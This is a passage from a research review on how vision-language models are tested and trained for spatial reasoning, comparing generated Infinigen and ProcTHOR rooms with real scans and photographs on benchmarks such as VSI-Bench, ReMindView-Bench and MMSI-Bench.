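
The researchers also tested whether models look for an object before counting it. They removed every frame that showed the object in question and gave models 16 of the remaining frames, so the correct count was always zero. In another version, the whole video was black. These are the percentages of correct answers to 997 counting questions:

| | Object's frames removed | Black video |
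|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B score similarly on ordinary counting questions, at 46.9 and 43.8 percent. But when the video is black, Qwen detects that it shows nothing, while InternVL consistently answers "2". On object sizes, InternVL scored 48.6 percent with a black video and 70.2 percent with the real one, so it can evidently estimate many sizes from the object's name.

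All six models with special spatial training scored below 10 percent when the object's frames were missing. Most had trained on questions generated the same way as VSI-Bench's, which never ask about objects that occur only once, so they may have learned that the answer is always at least two. That would be a narrower fault than ignoring the video, but it would have the same effect in this test.

Removing frames also removes whatever else those frames showed, a problem that deleting the object from a generated room would avoid.

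Real videos have real textures, lighting and mess, but their reference answers can be less reliable than those for generated rooms. If a model does well on generated rooms and badly on the real videos in VSI-Bench, the cause could be trouble with real images, a wrong label or a missing frame. A researcher has to rule out wrong labels and missing frames before concluding that results from generated rooms don't carry over to real ones.

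### Do factors have the same effect?

A benchmark such as ReMindView-Bench is meant to show which features of a scene cause errors. For that purpose, the size of each feature's effect on accuracy matters more than the overall score. A model could score 10 points lower on real rooms than on generated ones, yet lose the same amount of accuracy to clutter in both.

No study described so far measures the effect of clutter, camera distance or viewpoint in matching generated and real rooms. The available comparisons use generated and real pictures that don't match, and their results are mixed. Obstacles in CAPTURe had similar effects in synthetic pictures and photographs. In CVT-Bench, the gap between half turns and quarter turns was wider in generated scenes than in scanned ones. The misleading height clue, however, hurt Qwen3-VL-235B far more in photographs than in the generated corridor. The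 real scenes differ from the generated ones in objects, layout and difficulty, so realism may not explain the differences in results.

A better experiment would photograph a real room when tidy and when cluttered, build a digital copy of each state, and use the same camera positions and questions throughout. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

(tidy real − cluttered real) − (tidy generated − cluttered generated)

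It would take many questions to estimate this precisely. If accuracy is about 50 percent and each of the four conditions has n independent questions, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1.96 / √n

With 1,000 questions per condition, the margin of error is ±6.2 points, so the experiment could miss a five-point difference in the effect of clutter. A margin of ±2 points would require about 9,600 questions per condition. Asking the same questions in all four conditions should reduce both the margin and the number of questions needed.

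### Training on generated homes

There is more evidence on whether training with generated rooms helps with real ones. For SIMS-V, Brown and colleagues filmed ProcTHOR homes with a simulated camera that turned in a full circle at the centre of each room. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 25,000 questions about distance in metres, relative direction and order of appearance. Its average score rose from 36.0 to 44.4 percent on VSI-Bench, and it rose from 30.7 to 38.4 percent on VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned version with fewer non-visual shortcuts.

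The gains varied greatly between tasks. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Task | In the training set | VSI-Bench | Pruned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | Yes | +26.4 | +26.1 |
| Distance in metres | Yes | +20.0 | +16.1 |
| Relative direction | Yes | +4.9 | +1.3 |
| Relative distance | No | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Room size | No | +14.0 | +15.5 |
| Object count | No | −3.2 | −2.9 |
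| Object size | No | −5.7 | −2.4 |

The gain on relative distance questions is the best sign of transfer, because the model had not trained on such questions and the gain hardly shrank in the pruned version. The model probably learned something about estimating distances that also helped it compare them.

The evidence for transfer is much less convincing for relative direction, even though the training included it. The trained model scored 47.3 percent on VSI-Bench, slightly below the 47.9 percent for always giving the most common answer. On the pruned version of the benchmark, the gain from training is small enough to be due to chance. Pruning also removed most of the medium-difficulty direction questions, so the difference in gain between the two versions may have more than one cause.

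After the same training, a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved in relative distance by only 1.0 point on VSI-Bench and 4.2 points on the pruned version. Its relative-direction score rose by 6.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. Both models gained less in relative direction on the pruned version than on the original, but only LLaVA-Video had a large gain in relative distance on VSI-Bench.

Training on generated data can also make a model worse at the task being trained. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video on 5,000 counting questions that required a numerical answer, its counting score on VSI-Bench fell by 22.4 points. They suggest the greater variety of objects in their questions may be the reason. A habit of answering "2" also helps a model's score on VSI-Bench, so training that breaks this habit could lower the score even if the model gets better at counting.

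### Training on Infinigen rooms

Two studies from 2026 used Infinigen, the same generator as ReMindView-Bench. In one, *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model that can produce images and text, on 7,921 questions about 1,584 Infinigen scenes. Each question came with two overlapping pictures. They then tested it on new Infinigen scenes and on five benchmarks of real images.

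| Training | Generated scenes | Average on five real-image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| Questions and answers | 80.6% | 35.1% |
| Also drawing a panorama | 85.2% | 37.6% |
| Panorama, with part of one picture hidden | 84.0% | 40.0% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by 54 points on generated scenes but by less than 2 points on real images. High accuracy on new rooms from the same generator is therefore poor evidence that a model will be accurate on real rooms.

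In the last two rows, the model draws a panorama of the room before answering. With ordinary training, it learned to draw the panorama but made little use of it when answering. Yang and colleagues therefore hid half of one input picture from the part of the model that writes the answer, but not from the part that draws the panorama. The model then had to get the missing information from its drawing. When they blocked access to the drawing in a later test, accuracy fell on most of the real-image benchmarks they checked, so the model had learned to rely on it.

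The improvement on real images was uneven. More than half of the 6.7-point gain came from one benchmark, the multi-view part of BLINK, where accuracy rose from 45.1 to 62.4 percent on only 133 questions. On MMSI-Bench, accuracy fell from 26.9 to 26.0 percent.

Xu and colleagues got a much larger gain on MMSI-Bench with MV-STRIDE. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 99,000 questions from Infinigen rooms, and another copy on as many questions from ScanNet++, a collection of scanned real rooms. Accuracy rose from 29.2 to 36.7 percent with the generated rooms and to 37.5 percent with the real ones. *Think with 3D* (2025) reports that MMSI-Bench has 1,000 questions, so the difference between the two is eight questions and could easily be due to chance.

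On this test, generated rooms were about as useful as scans. Replacing half of the generated questions with questions about real rooms gave a score of 38.0 percent, and using both full sets gave 39.4 percent. Xu and colleagues think the sources complement each other because generated rooms provide exact geometry and scans provide realistic images. But the full combination also has twice as many questions, and the half-and-half mixture led to only five more correct answers than scans alone.

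The two studies found different gains on MMSI-Bench from training on Infinigen rooms. Ordinary training in the BAGEL study raised accuracy by only half a point. Xu and colleagues found a larger gain, but they used a different model and about 12 times as many questions, and their questions required combining pictures in ways that resemble parts of MMSI-Bench. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain.

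Among the fully trained versions, the one that scored highest on MMSI-Bench had learned from both kinds of room and other datasets. Its results suggest that the effect of training depends on the type of question. Its score rose from 27.9 to 66.3 percent on questions relating a camera to an object, but fell from 29.8 to 22.7 percent on multi-step questions.

The training questions also contained errors. People and a language model checked a sample from both sources and found 88.0 percent of the questions and answers correct. Even with exact coordinates, a program can still write an ambiguous question or choose an object that is hard to see.

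The Lego photographs in SpaRRTa provide evidence that does not depend on a VLM's written answers. Two kinds of probe trained on the same photographs, one from scratch and one after training on rendered scenes. The second kind did better on the photographs for 12 of the 13 encoders, by 10 points on average across all 13, so training on rendered scenes helped. Kargin and colleagues do not report how the second kind did before it trained on any photographs, which is the situation of a VLM trained only on generated rooms.

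Cao and colleagues' training gains on the odd-one-out test leave this question open, because their questions mixed rooms from generated and other sources.

### The objection that generated tests are too narrow

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach of testing models with synthetic scenes and templated questions. They argue that such tests reduce clutter, make objects too uniform and omit much of what makes real scenes difficult. Models can then appear to have mastered a skill but fail at it when conditions change.

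Their own test has 1,400 questions about pictures from the web and photographs they took. It covers 30 kinds of task, including reflections, stability and whether a path exists between two places. An average picture has about 21 objects, 12 of them only partly visible. Most single pictures in ReMindView-Bench show three to nine objects, although its software does not count those that are mostly hidden.

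The objection is right about what generated rooms leave out. A test with 22 templates and furniture from one generator cannot show how a model handles a glass door or a pile of laundry. But Wasi and colleagues do not measure whether this makes generated tests too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1 percent on their multiple-choice questions, which use photographs, and 43.1 percent on ReMindView-Bench, which uses generated rooms. After correcting for chance, the scores are 33 percent and at most 18 percent. The questions differ, but the generated test was harder for this model.

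Variety also makes it harder to isolate the cause of an error, and isolating causes is the main reason for generating rooms. *LRR-Bench* (2025) uses the block-shaped world of the game Minecraft for its tests of movement and rotation. It argues that failure to recognise objects cannot explain the low scores on these tests, because models identified the objects almost perfectly. This is a useful check, but a model can name an object correctly and still misread which way it faces because the graphics are crude.

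The criticism of fixed formats has better support, although the evidence comes from photographs. Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40 percent of their own questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose by 11 points on multiple-choice questions but by only 1 point when it had to answer in its own words. Even with real images, a model can evidently learn the format of a test more than the skill being tested.

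Across their models, accuracy was also much lower without answer options, partly because the models lost the benefit of lucky guesses. GPT-5-mini scored 54.3 percent with options, or 39 percent after correcting for chance, and 40.9 percent without them. InternVL3.5-72B had almost the same corrected score with options, 40 percent, but scored only 23.4 percent without them. ReMindView-Bench uses only multiple choice, so it could not distinguish between two models like these. Its metadata could also support open questions, such as ones that ask for a direction in degrees and are scored by the size of the error.

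### What still pictures leave out

ReMindView-Bench doesn't test whether a model would detect that it needs another view, or where it would go to get one. The software chooses the four pictures in advance and moves any camera whose view of the target is blocked. In a real room, a person can walk around an armchair to see what is behind it. The choice of views can matter, as GPT-5's higher score with ViewNavigator suggests.

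A robot can also usually measure how far it has driven and turned, while a model given four pictures taken around a sofa has to infer how the camera moved. Low scores on object-centric sets may therefore partly reflect a problem that a robot would not have. But a robot has to update its estimate of the room's layout over many small movements, and small errors can add up.

Mistakes have different consequences when a system acts on its answers. A model that answers "left" instead of "right" in a still-picture test loses one point and gets no feedback. If a robot turns left by mistake, its camera shows a wall where it expected a lamp, and it can correct itself, but it may also knock over a vase. Still-picture scores could therefore underestimate a system that checks its mistakes or overestimate one that doesn't. Kargin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, which leaves out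 changes over time, the effects of actions, distances in metres and the direction an object faces.

Recorded video only partly fills the gap. It shows movement, but the person filming chose the views, and the model cannot return to an earlier spot for another look. Generated rooms have an advantage because the software can render the view from any position the model chooses, move an object when the model pushes it, and recompute the correct answer. A scanned room can also provide new viewpoints, but only where the reconstruction has no holes.
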